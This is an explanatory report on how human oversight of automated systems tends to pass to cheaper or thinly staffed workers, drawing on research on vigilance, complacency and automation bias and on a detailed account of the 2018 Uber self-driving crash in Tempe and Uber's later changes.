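# When automation leaves the human checks to cheaper, less-skilled workers

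## Why the remaining human checks go to cheaper workers, and what good checking requires

Residual oversight is the watching, checking and correcting that people still do after a machine has taken over the main task. A self-driving test car carries a person who must take control if the software fails. A social media company runs posts through automated filters and sends the doubtful ones to a human reviewer. Translators correct a machine's draft instead of starting from the source text, and AI companies pay people to grade the answers their models give. The job titles vary, so this report calls anyone who does this kind of work an *overseer*.

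In many of these jobs, the overseer has less pay, training and authority than the person who did the original job, though there are some large exceptions. This matters beyond the labour market because engineers, regulators and the public often count on the overseer to stop the machine's mistakes before they hurt anyone. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as deliberately monitoring an AI system, and intervening when needed, to reduce the risks of using it. The researchers judge its effectiveness by how far it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm, so a company can fully staff its monitoring room and still have ineffective oversight.

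### Pay, skill, numbers, time

The phrase "cheaper, less-skilled workers" runs together four things that an employer can change one at a time.

Pay is what an hour of the overseer's time costs. It is weak evidence, taken alone, of how well the person checks.

An overseer's skill has two parts. The first is knowledge of the underlying job. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of physicians, who are better placed to notice a machine's wrong diagnosis if they have long experience with the disease. The second is knowing where the machine tends to fail and how to override it. Practice on a system's past errors can help people spot similar ones later, and a low-paid worker may have had plenty of that practice when a senior specialist has had none.

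An employer can also make oversight cheaper without changing anyone's wage, by giving each overseer more to watch. One person may watch a single car or be responsible for a whole group of them. Management researchers call the number each person oversees the span of control. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) apply the idea to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps with little human direction. They ask how many agents a human expert can oversee without excessive fatigue and with an acceptably low error rate. The answer depends on the field and on how much the organisation values reliability over cost.

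Time and authority are the last of the four. Time covers the seconds available per case and the length of a shift. Authority is the power to stop or overrule the machine, and it has to work in practice. Sterz and colleagues warn about "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or actions that the workplace ignores by default. Even an expensive specialist can do little useful checking with a few seconds per case and no power to stop anything.

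### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, makes the classic argument about the work that automation leaves to people. It discusses industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits.

Her argument starts with the designer, who regards the human operator as unreliable and inefficient and tries to remove them from the system. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. These can be an arbitrary collection that nobody planned as a job or built much support for. The operator now has to watch that the automatic system is working and, when it is not, take over or call someone more experienced.

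Taking over requires skills that the new job does not exercise. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level in a few smooth actions, while a beginner repeatedly overshoots and corrects. Physical skills fade without use, so a person who ran the plant by hand for years and then spent years watching a computer run it may handle it like a beginner. Knowledge fades too. People learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens, and Bainbridge doubts that classroom teaching without practice leaves much behind. Operators also need to know what the plant is doing right now. In manual plants, they would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for it, but an operator responding to a sudden failure has no time to do this. Operators must also take over when something has already gone wrong, which is when the process needs an operator of more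 than average skill.

Bainbridge asks whether an unskilled operator could do the monitoring, which looks easier, and she raises several difficulties. People cannot keep their attention on a quiet display for long. An alarm can detect problems for them, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. A manager can require a written log, but people can write down numbers without taking them in. The operator also needs to know what correct behaviour looks like, which takes training or special displays when the process changes over time. The most serious difficulty is that the company installed the computer because it makes these decisions better than the operator does. The operator cannot recompute each decision in real time and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. It is hard to see why human judgement that was too poor to make the decision should be good enough to approve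 it.

Bainbridge reports a concern that the first overseers of an automated plant rely on skills they gained by running it by hand, which their successors will never have. She concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may require the greatest spending on operator training. A company that hires a cheaper overseer because the job rarely requires action is doing the opposite.

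*Ironies of Automation* is a short paper that reasons from a modest set of studies, and not all of it applies to checking documents. A translator correcting a draft can reread a sentence without a physical process going out of control in the meantime. But the translator still needs to know what a right answer looks like. The paper's account of pay is also relevant, though it runs against the usual pattern of checks going to cheaper workers. Bainbridge describes deskilled workers, whose jobs automation had reduced to monitoring, who kept their high pay and held out for it as the last symbol of a status the work no longer justified. Today's contract reviewers often have no earlier skill to lose or wage to defend.

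Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply her argument to AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. Agents ask for permission so often that users stop paying close attention to what they approve. People who learn a task with an agent's help may never build the skill they would need to check its work. This is a position paper, and some of its evidence is early. They also argue that almost the whole burden of overseeing agents now falls on users, whose checking costs the developer nothing.

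### Why attention fails

Vigilance is sustained attention to a scene where something needing action rarely happens. Mackworth's studies of radar operators, published in 1948, showed that detection gets worse the longer a person watches. Bainbridge drew on his work to estimate that even a highly motivated person can stay vigilant for about half an hour. Sharpe and Tyndall's *Designing for human attention* reports later findings that lifeguards' vigilance declined within five minutes in complex conditions, and that intensive training did not let elite military personnel stay highly vigilant indefinitely. Experience helps lifeguards scan the water more efficiently, but it does not remove the limit on vigilance.

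Schedules do more to keep people alert, because attention recovers quickly after a short break. Air traffic control schedules breaks at intervals based on this research. Motivation also helps: in one experiment, people's accuracy returned to its starting level after they learned that the remaining length of the task depended on how well they did. So an employer can make overseers somewhat more alert by spending on working conditions and, mainly, on more staff for the rota. This can be worthwhile at any level of skill.

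Automation complacency is a different problem, in which people watch a machine less closely because it has usually worked. Even a rested person can fall into it. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and found that it appears when other tasks compete with the machine for a person's attention. Both experts and novices showed it, and simple practice did not cure it. Sterz and colleagues point out that a person with several things to do has good reason to look away from the one that never goes wrong. If nothing bad follows, looking away becomes a habit. The danger became widely known after an Uber test car with a safety driver on board killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

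Automation bias is accepting a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgement. It produces errors of omission, where a person does nothing because the machine gave no warning, and errors of commission, where a person follows bad advice. Parasuraman and Manzey found it in both experts and novices, and in teams as well as individuals, and they concluded that neither training nor instructions prevent it. As one remedy, researchers have proposed that overseers make up their own minds before they see the machine's answer. But the overseer then repeats the whole job, which the company automated to save labour.

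Checking takes skill as well as attention, so the fact that experts get bored and deferential like everyone else doesn't by itself justify hiring cheaper reviewers. A reviewer who doesn't know the target language will pass a mistranslation even when paying full attention. Measuring how much skill adds in practice requires experiments.

### Why the check looks like a place to save

The remaining checks go to cheaper workers largely because skilled and unskilled checking can look the same from outside. A person overseeing a good machine just clicks a button or does nothing visible. If the machine is right nine times in ten, an untrained person who approves everything will agree with the best expert on about nine cases in ten, and a manager who samples a few decisions may see no difference between them.

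The work is also easy to move. It often arrives as separate cases on a screen, each needing a short answer, and a vendor (an outside firm that employs overseers on the company's behalf) can handle them in bulk wherever wages are low. Tomašev and colleagues observe that people can hand tasks to less trusted outsiders more easily when the tasks need little background knowledge. Tasks whose results are hard to verify call for trusted workers or expensive supervision. Tomašev and colleagues also draw on transaction cost economics, which explains how a firm chooses between doing work itself and buying it. The firm compares the cost of its own staff with the cost of a contract, including negotiating it and monitoring the contractor. This comparison can easily mislead when the work is checking. The client can count cases per hour with little effort, but to count the errors a vendor missed, it has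 to pay someone competent to redo the checks.

Finally, overseers add costs to a system meant to cut them. Wage savings appear in the accounts at once, while a missed error may surface months later or harm someone with no connection to the firm. Some companies may also want a person in place for reasons other than catching errors. Bainbridge noted that the public will not accept certain high-risk systems without a human in them, and Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight for high-risk AI. A firm that only wants to show that a person was present can hire the cheapest worker available.

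### When the leftover work gets better paid

Automation does not always lower pay for the work that remains. In *Expertise*, the economists Autor and Thompson (2025) offer a theory of when that work gains value and when it loses it. The theory assumes that tasks require different levels of expertise, and that a worker can do any task at or below their own level but none above it. A job is a bundle of tasks, and everyone in the job must be able to do all the tasks that machines have not taken over.

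When a company automates the expert tasks in a job, the remaining work is easier and more people qualify for it. As they enter the job, wages fall and employment grows. If the company automates the routine support tasks instead, the remaining work is harder on average. Fewer people qualify, so wages rise and employment shrinks.

Two groups of American clerks illustrate the difference. Computers took over much of the routine work of both. Accounting clerks lost basic bookkeeping and kept the problem-solving. Between 1980 and 2018, their number fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their typical hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, rose from $13.07 to $18.17. Inventory clerks lost the tracking and price calculations and kept the counting and stocking. Over the same period, their number grew from 538,000 to 1.48 million and their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43. The pattern holds more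 widely. Across 303 occupations, a rise of one standard deviation in required expertise went with an 18% rise in wages, according to *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026), a plain-language account of the same research. The research measured expertise indirectly, by how rare and specialised the words in a task's description are.

Checking can be expert or inexpert work, depending on the occupation. Proofreading, in their example, is an inexpert task for a professor and an expert one for an editorial assistant. So if a machine drafts the routine reports and leaves the difficult ones to a specialist, the theory predicts better pay for fewer specialists. If the machine makes the difficult judgements and leaves someone to monitor it, the theory predicts lower pay for more workers.

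The theory only partly fits residual oversight, because Autor and Thompson assume that the leftover tasks stay in the old job. They do not model why, but they suggest that splitting tasks up is often impractical. For example, a traveller cannot fully delegate an expense claim because only the traveller knows why the money was spent. A company that sends its checking to a vendor assumes that the checking can be separated from the rest of the job. A few experts may keep the hard cases, and perhaps earn more for them, while a new occupation with lower entry requirements takes the rest. American wage data would not cover the work that goes abroad.

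A second gap in the model is its assumption that a worker without the expertise for a task cannot do it, which is not true of checking. Someone unqualified to translate a contract can still approve a translation of it, and the approval looks the same whether or not they understood what was on the screen.

### Measuring a check

An employer can measure how good overseers are with two numbers. The hit rate is the share of machine errors that an overseer catches, and the false alarm rate is the share of correct machine outputs that the overseer rejects. The second number is needed because someone who rejects everything has a perfect hit rate. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, points out that a test that scores only hits rewards suspicion. A better test includes true but surprising statements alongside the errors and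 also counts false alarms.

Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology, combines the two rates. Write $H$ for the hit rate and $F$ for the false alarm rate, and let $\Phi^{-1}$ convert a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. Then

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(H) + \Phi^{-1}(F)\right].$$

Sensitivity measures how well the overseer tells bad outputs from good ones. The criterion measures how much evidence of a problem the overseer wants before rejecting an output, and a negative value means the overseer rejects readily. If two overseers both catch 90% of errors, an employer who counts only caught errors would rate them equally. But if one wrongly rejects 10% of good outputs, that person's sensitivity is about 2.6 and their criterion is zero. If the other wrongly rejects 60%, their sensitivity is only about 1.0 and their criterion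 is about −0.8.

Sterz and colleagues propose four conditions for good checking. The overseer needs the power to change what happens, enough knowledge to see the risk and what to do about it, enough self-control to stay on the task, and the intention to do the job properly. The proposal is conceptual and not based on measurement, but it helps show what each kind of saving damages. Less skill and less time both reduce knowledge, and in extreme cases too little time also removes the power to act. A dull job undermines self-control. Rules that look harmless can weaken intentions. For example, if anyone who overrides the machine must file a report, an overseer with doubts has a reason to keep quiet. Low pay is not on their list of inhibitors, but it may matter because it affects motivation or because it tends to accompany the inhibitors they do list.

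In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave people who knew the subject 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of two exercises with 41 student answers each, which is under 15 seconds an answer. Many tried to check every answer and found that both ineffective and frustrating. They had the skill but too little time, and afterwards they asked for, among other things, a clearer idea of their role.

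### What a cheaper check costs

Suppose a firm is choosing who should review 2,000 cases that a machine has processed, and the machine made errors in 200 of them. Each case takes a minute to review, so the work takes a little over 33 hours. A specialist at $60 an hour catches 90% of the errors, so the review costs $2,000 and 20 errors are missed. A cheaper worker at $15 an hour catches 60%, so the review costs $500 and 80 errors are missed.

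The firm saves $1,500 and lets through 60 more errors, which is a saving of $25 per extra error. Using the cheaper worker instead of the specialist saves money overall only if each extra error costs the firm less than that.

False alarms reduce the saving from using the cheaper worker. Suppose the specialist wrongly rejects 5% of the 1,800 correct outputs and the cheaper worker wrongly rejects 20%. With the cheaper worker, someone has to redo 270 more good outputs. At $2 each, that costs $540 and lowers the break-even point to $16.

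The firm could also spend the specialist's $2,000 on four cheaper workers per case and reject whatever any of them rejects. If their mistakes were independent, the four together would catch about 97% of the errors, more than the specialist does, but they would also reject about 59% of the correct outputs. Independence is an optimistic assumption, because untrained readers often miss the same errors. Alternatively, the firm could keep the specialist and allow 15 seconds a case instead of a minute. This would also cut the bill to $500, without changing anyone's pay or qualifications. Whether it is better than hiring the cheaper worker depends on how many more errors the specialist misses when rushed.

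If the machine improves so that only 20 of the 2,000 cases contain an error, the cheaper worker misses six more errors than the specialist does. The saving is still $1,500, so the specialist is worth hiring only if a missed error costs more than $250. By this calculation, the case for cheaper checking gets stronger as the machine improves, but the calculation holds the hit rates fixed. Bainbridge's argument and the research on complacency both give reason to expect those rates to fall as errors become rare.

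All of this assumes that the firm pays for its errors. If each of the 60 extra misses does $100 of harm and the firm bears only $5 of it, the firm loses $300 and keeps $1,200 of its $1,500. Its customers or strangers lose $5,700. The decision is sound by the firm's own accounts, but it causes a net loss of $4,500 overall.

These hit rates also leave out the cases that the machine never sent to anyone. Sterz and colleagues say that good preselection of cases can help overseers by giving them fewer outputs to study, but overseers can catch errors only in the cases they receive. If the machine handled another 98,000 cases by itself and got 300 of them wrong, there were 500 errors in all. The specialist caught 180 of them, or 36%, and the cheaper worker caught 120, or 24%. Paying a higher wage would not have caught the 300 errors in the cases the machine handled by itself, because nobody was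 checking those cases.

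## Uber's safety drivers and the 2018 death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that was driving itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. It was the first time a self-driving car had killed a pedestrian. The car belonged to Uber's self-driving unit, the Advanced Technologies Group. In the driver's seat was Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, whose job was to take control if the software failed. Uber called its safety drivers "vehicle operators".

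Few failures of residual oversight are this well documented. The car recorded what its software was doing, and a camera recorded where Vasquez was looking. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, spent 20 months on the case and published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Vasquez was not watching the road. But Uber had trained her, paid her fairly well and given her a performance bonus a few months earlier, which makes it harder to attribute the crash simply to a careless worker in an unskilled job.

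### The last six seconds

The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes and was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test route. Herzberg was crossing where there was no crosswalk. The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away, which left enough time to stop. The software then repeatedly changed how it classified her and where it predicted she would go.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path |
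|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
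| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The software predicted an object's path from its type and its previous positions. Whenever it reclassified an object, it discarded the previous positions and started again. Herzberg was walking steadily towards the car's lane, but the software reclassified her so often that it kept discarding the positions that showed this. It treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber had trained its operators to watch for jaywalkers. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers.

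At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her. At 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible, and the software recognised an emergency. It then held off braking for one second, which Uber called action suppression. The pause gave the software time to check that the hazard was real and gave the operator time to take over, but the car did not alert the operator that the pause had begun. Uber told the NTSB that it had added the pause because it was concerned that false alarms could make the car brake violently and unnecessarily.

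The pause ended 0.2 seconds before impact. The car sounded an alarm and started to plan a gradual slowdown. Vasquez took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and she braked 0.7 seconds afterwards.

### Why the operator was the main emergency brake

The car had two automatic systems that could brake in an emergency. Uber had limited one of them and switched off the other.

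Uber limited its own software's braking to 7 metres per second squared, or about 0.71 g, although the car could manage about 0.92 g on that road. Uber also limited how fast the braking could build up, to 5 metres per second cubed, so the software needed 7 ÷ 5 = 1.4 seconds to reach its full permitted braking. It detected the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, so it could not have reached full permitted braking in time even without the one-second hold. If the software calculated that its permitted braking would not prevent a collision, it sounded the alarm and slowed the car gently, rather than braking hard to make the collision less severe.

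The second system was Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists, warn the driver and brake. It switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two companies said the systems' radars used the same frequencies and were likely to interfere with each other. Volvo also hadn't designed the brakes to choose between commands from two sources.

After the crash, Volvo simulated what its system would have done, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking at 1.4 seconds. Without the driver's help, the simulated car missed her in 17 of the 20 variations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result, and the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation, recreated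 the scene on a closed course with the same model of car and a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. The NTSB concluded that in some respects Uber's software was worse at avoiding collisions than the system it had replaced.

That left the operator, who was "relied on to intervene and take action," according to the NTSB's preliminary report, quoted in Popular Science's *The role of humans in self-driving cars is even more complicated*.

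An attentive operator could probably have done so. The streetlights were on and nothing blocked the view. The investigators estimated that an attentive person would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking. That estimate may be a little generous, because it allows no time for waiting to see whether the car would slow down by itself. Uber expected operators to intervene only when a collision was imminent, so they had to decide how long to trust the software, and the car gave them no sign that anything was wrong.

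### Hiring, training and pay

Uber asked applicants for little driving experience, according to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman’s Factual Report*. People aged 23 or over needed one year of it, and those aged 21 or 22 needed three. They could have up to three minor traffic violations but no major ones in the past three years, and nothing as serious as drunk driving in the past seven. They had to pass an interview, a criminal background check and a written test of driving knowledge. They did not need a commercial driver's licence, because the test cars were too light to count as commercial vehicles under federal rules. Uber set similar standards for its ordinary ride-hailing drivers, who had to be at least 21 and have a year of licensed driving in the United States.

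The training was more demanding than the hiring. It lasted at least three weeks and began with classroom lessons on company policy. On a closed course, trainees practised with motorised dummies that stood in for pedestrians. They learned to keep their hands just above the steering wheel and a foot just above the brake while the car drove itself. Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022), an article based on interviews with Vasquez and her colleagues, reports that trainers programmed the cars to make mistakes and that Uber dropped recruits who handled them badly. Those who passed a written test and a driving test then spent a week on public roads with an experienced operator.

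Operators in Tempe earned about $20 to $24 an hour with full benefits, which Wired describes as solidly middle-class for the area. That comes to roughly $42,000 to $50,000 a year for a 40-hour week. Operators in Pittsburgh, Uber's other main test site, earned $24 an hour, according to Route Fifty's *Uber Has Terminated Its Self-driving Car Operators In Pittsburgh*. Many operators had previously worked as cleaners, delivery drivers or ordinary Uber drivers. Vasquez had driven part-time for Uber and worked for several firms as a content moderator, deciding whether social media posts broke the rules.

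The usual pattern, in which cheaper, less-skilled workers check the machine, does not fit this case well. Uber was trying to automate the work of its ride-hailing drivers, who were independent contractors. The operators had steadier jobs and far more training than those drivers. They also had authority over the car and could take control by touching the wheel or a pedal.

Uber had 254 operators, 16 supervisors and 40 test cars in Tempe. Vasquez worked four ten-hour shifts a week, from 4:00 p.m. to 2:30 a.m. By the time of the crash, she had spent 152 hours in cars that were driving themselves and had covered the same loop 73 times. Uber required a break after at most four and a half hours of continuous driving and recommended one every two and a half. Bainbridge estimated that a motivated person can stay vigilant for only half an hour, and both intervals are several times longer.

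### From two operators to one

When Vasquez joined in the summer of 2017, two people rode in each test car. The one in the driver's seat watched the road and was ready to take over. The other sat in the passenger seat with a laptop, tracked the car's route and noted anything unusual that the car or other road users did.

The driver also called out obstacles and signs, such as a cyclist ahead or a stop sign, and the passenger confirmed on the laptop whether the software had detected them, according to Wired. The routine was meant to test the software, but it also helped keep the driver's attention on the road. A driver who stopped looking would have had nothing to call out, and the passenger would have noticed within a minute or so.

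In September and October 2017 Uber gave both jobs to one person. It had fitted the cars with a tablet on which the operator could record an event with one or two taps. Uber told the NTSB that the tablet made note-taking simple enough for one person and that the change let it put more test cars on the road. Accounts differ on whether Uber also wanted to save money. Some employees told Wired they had heard that the company wanted to spread its labour costs over more miles, and Uber denied that cost was a factor. But a person familiar with the matter told Quartz, in a story carried by Route Fifty, that Uber had called the single operator a step towards having nobody in the car and had also admitted it was cutting costs.

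The two motives are hard to separate, because putting one operator in each car instead of two lets the same staff cover twice as many car-hours. Former employees remember Uber's managers telling operators to "crush miles", and by late 2017 the company said its test cars were covering 84,000 miles a week. Uber reduced the cost of oversight per mile without cutting wages or lowering its hiring standards.

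Jonathan Barentine, who ran operator training in Tempe, had to retrain the staff to work alone. He told Wired that a solo operator would typically test only more mature versions of the software, and that his colleagues in training were "very uneasy" about the change. The NTSB also criticised the change. The second person had been an extra observer and a reminder to the driver of what the job was. The remaining operator had more to do and sometimes had to look away from the road to use the tablet.

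Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, argued in a separate statement that Uber had dropped the observer partly because everything was going so well. He called this automation complacency, a term that normally describes the person at the controls, and applied it to the managers who decided how many people to put in each car.

### What the cameras recorded

Each test car had a camera pointing at the operator. On the night of the crash, the car spent 39 minutes on public roads and was moving for 31.5 of them. Vasquez spent 34% of the moving time, or nearly 11 minutes, looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds and came on the first lap, on the stretch of road where the car later hit Herzberg.

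Vasquez looked down 23 times in the nearly three minutes before the crash. Seven of those glances lasted three seconds or more. The last began about six seconds before impact, at almost the same moment the radar detected Herzberg. It lasted about five seconds, during which the car travelled more than 300 feet. Vasquez told investigators she had been attending to the tablet, but the tablet's data showed no interaction at that time. Records from the streaming service Hulu showed that her phone had been playing a television show since 9:16 p.m., shortly before the car reached the public road.

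Uber banned phone use at the wheel and could dismiss operators for it. Supervisors could check for violations by watching recordings from the inward-facing cameras, but Uber told the NTSB that these spot checks were infrequent and usually followed a report that someone had broken a rule. Uber could not document how often they took place because it kept records only when a check found an infraction. One supervisor told Wired that managers had not wanted operators to feel spied on and mostly trusted them to police themselves.

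Between April 2017 and February 2018, these checks caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule. Uber retrained nine and dismissed nine. The true number of offenders was probably higher, since supervisors watched so little video. Nobody knows how many hours they watched to find those 18, so we can't tell from this count how common phone use was.

Investigators found no sign that anyone at Uber had ever reviewed a recording of Vasquez. No colleague had reported her, and she had no disciplinary record. She received a bonus for the last quarter of 2017 for professionalism, collaboration and initiative. An operator could do well on all three without watching the road, and a manager would have had to watch the video to find out.

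Regular checks of the video would not have taken long. If each of the 16 supervisors had watched one hour a week, together they could have seen almost four minutes of every operator's driving. In the three minutes before the crash, Vasquez looked down nearly eight times a minute. If she had behaved like this on other nights, a few minutes of video would probably have shown it.

### Weighing the explanations

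Lack of skill is the weakest explanation for the crash. The NTSB ruled out Vasquez's licence, her driving experience and her knowledge of the system as factors. She failed because she was watching her phone instead of the road, and a better driver doing the same would also have looked up about one second before impact.

In 2013, Google let its own employees use self-driving cars for their commutes and told them to watch the road. According to Wired, they typed on their phones, curled their eyelashes and slept while riding on the highway. Google ended the experiment within weeks and decided to aim for cars that needed no human overseer.

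However, Uber may well have had a skill problem among its other operators. Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving truck division, warned executives that several of the car programme's backup drivers "appear to not have been properly vetted or trained", as Fortune (2018) reported. He also complained that cars were being damaged nearly every other day. But Miller asked the company to restore the second operator and run far fewer cars, so he did not think better training alone would be enough.

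Companies could also treat concentration as a skill. An expert told KJZZ (2018), an Arizona radio station, that prolonged focus takes talents not everybody has and that companies should consider setting specific qualifications for the job. Uber's hiring tests covered driving records and knowledge of the road, but not the ability to watch an uneventful road for hours. Selecting for that ability might have helped somewhat, though the research on vigilance gives little reason to think Uber could have found people who didn't tire at all.

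Monotony explains more of Vasquez's distraction. During her last trip, the car prompted her to take over only once, for about ten seconds. Operators told Wired that concentrating had been easier in the early days, when the cars made frequent and dramatic mistakes. The NTSB described her long distraction as a typical effect of complacency and noted that people detect a machine's failures less reliably when failures are rare.

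But boredom that night can't be the whole explanation. Vasquez put her phone in the console while the car was still in the garage, and the show was playing before she reached the road. She had decided in advance that she would not need to watch closely, perhaps because dozens of earlier loops had given her that impression. The NTSB also called one of her long looks at the phone deliberate. Some of her colleagues judged her more harshly. Flavio Beltran, an operator whom Uber had dismissed for taking a photo at the wheel, rejected any comparison between his lapse and hers. All the operators drove the same dull loops, so monotony alone does not explain her conduct.

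The loss of the second operator helps to fill that gap. It would have been hard to stream a television show beside a colleague who was waiting for the next call. Beltran and another dismissed operator, Adam Caplinger, said they would not have used their phones if a second person had still been in the car. Caplinger took a picture at a red light on his first day alone and reported himself. When managers showed him the video, he saw that he had kept typing after the car moved off, which he did not remember. The claim that solo operators used their phones more is plausible, but it rests on testimony, and both men had reason to blame company policy for their dismissals. Uber recorded 18 violations over a period that included both staffing arrangements, with no breakdown between the two.

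A second operator would have helped more by keeping the driver's eyes on the road than by spotting Herzberg. That person might have been looking at the laptop and, even if they saw her, could only have shouted a warning. Regular video checks could have had some of the same effect on the driver.

A lapse of attention was so dangerous because of the machine's design. If Volvo's simulations are roughly right, its system would probably have saved Herzberg's life while Vasquez was still looking at her phone. Uber later ran its own simulation with software from September 2018, which allowed for jaywalking and no longer discarded an object's previous positions. That version recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time to avoid her. Like Volvo, Uber was testing its own product against a crash it already knew about.

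The evidence suggests that Vasquez could stop watching the road because she was alone, the work was dull and nobody checked on her. Her inattention killed someone because Uber had left the car with no other effective way to brake in an emergency. Hiring a more skilled driver would not have changed these conditions.

The NTSB ranked these causes differently, naming Vasquez's failure to monitor the road, because she was distracted by her phone, as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision and failure to guard against complacency as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Visual Expert argues in a commentary that this finding fits badly with the board's own account of what went wrong at Uber. The objection has some merit, because the board had called her behaviour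 typical of people who watch automation, and a company can plan for typical behaviour. But the NTSB doesn't assign legal fault, unlike the prosecutors who later charged Vasquez, and it addressed a recommendation to Uber but none to the company's operators.

### Ford drivers and the same mistake

Drivers who are not at work also rely too much on automation. In March 2026 the NTSB (2026) reported on two fatal crashes involving BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free driving system, which steers and controls the car's speed but still requires the driver to watch the road.

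In February 2024 a Ford using BlueCruise hit a stationary car on a highway in San Antonio and killed its driver. Eight days later another hit two stationary cars in Philadelphia and killed both of their drivers. Neither the Ford's driver nor the system braked or steered in the moments before impact in either case. The NTSB concluded that overreliance on the automation contributed to both crashes.

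These drivers were not employed to monitor a car, and they had a personal interest in avoiding a crash, so it would be hard to blame their inattention on low wages or poor hiring. The Philadelphia case is weaker evidence because overreliance was one of several causes. Alcohol had impaired that driver, and cannabis may have made the impairment worse. According to the NTSB, the driver was also going about 27 mph over the speed limit in a work zone and had probably been using a phone.

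The BlueCruise investigation also showed a limit of using cameras to keep drivers attentive. Ford's system missed some glances away from the road and could not distinguish between a driver looking at the road and one looking at something in the same line of sight, such as a phone. An employer with such a system in every car could still miss distracted drivers.

### Mission specialists

Uber stopped all its tests on public roads after the crash. In May 2018 it closed the Tempe operation and laid off about 300 people. Route Fifty reported that in July Uber told about 100 operators in Pittsburgh that it had eliminated their jobs and would hire about 55 "mission specialists", a role they could apply for. According to CNNMoney, the specialists would have more technical training, work on the test track as well as on the road, and give developers more detailed feedback. Bryan Casey, a legal fellow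 at Stanford University, told CNNMoney that Uber had previously "gigified" safety while its competitors used stricter procedures for their safety drivers.

Uber also went back to two people in each car. While 100 operators working alone could staff 100 cars at once, 55 specialists working in pairs could staff only 27. Uber was accepting about half as much driving for each hour of labour, reversing the choice it had made in 2017.

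When testing resumed in December 2018, the specialist in the driver's seat had only to watch the road and take over if necessary. The one in the passenger seat handled the tablet and helped with the monitoring. The minimum training was still three weeks, as it had been for Vasquez, but the new course covered distraction, fatigue, emergency manoeuvres and how the two specialists should communicate. Applicants also had to pass a medical examination and a drug test.

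Uber changed the working conditions as well. Specialists could spend no more than four hours of a shift in the driver's seat and had to take a break after two. A new camera system sounded a chime if the specialist looked away from the road for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor, who reviewed the video. Supervisors no longer had to find time for spot checks or wait for a colleague to complain.

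The engineers removed the one-second hold and allowed the software to brake hard even when it could only reduce the force of a collision. They also let braking build up four times as fast. After they moved Uber's radars to a different frequency and worked out with Volvo which system should take priority, Volvo's emergency braking stayed on while Uber's software drove. Uber had earlier handled the conflict between the two systems by leaving emergency braking to the operator.

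Uber made all these changes together and restarted on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph, a speed at which a car needs much less distance to stop. As a result, no one can say how much the better-trained staff contributed. The NTSB gave particular credit to the second person and the live monitoring, saying they had begun to correct the weaknesses in supervision.

Pennsylvania's regulators drew a similar lesson. In July 2018, partly in response to the Tempe crash, the state published guidance asking companies that tested above 25 mph to either put a second person in the front seat or give a lone operator enhanced training. The state accepted extra skill in place of extra staff, but none of the companies chose that option. By November 2019, all those testing in the state had two people in each car.

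Arizona had regulated testing more loosely from the start. Its oversight committee for self-driving vehicles met only twice, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*. By November 2019, 20 months after Herzberg's death, the state had not changed its rules for tests with a person in the car, and another company could still test there with one operator, as Uber had.

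## Remote assistants for driverless taxis

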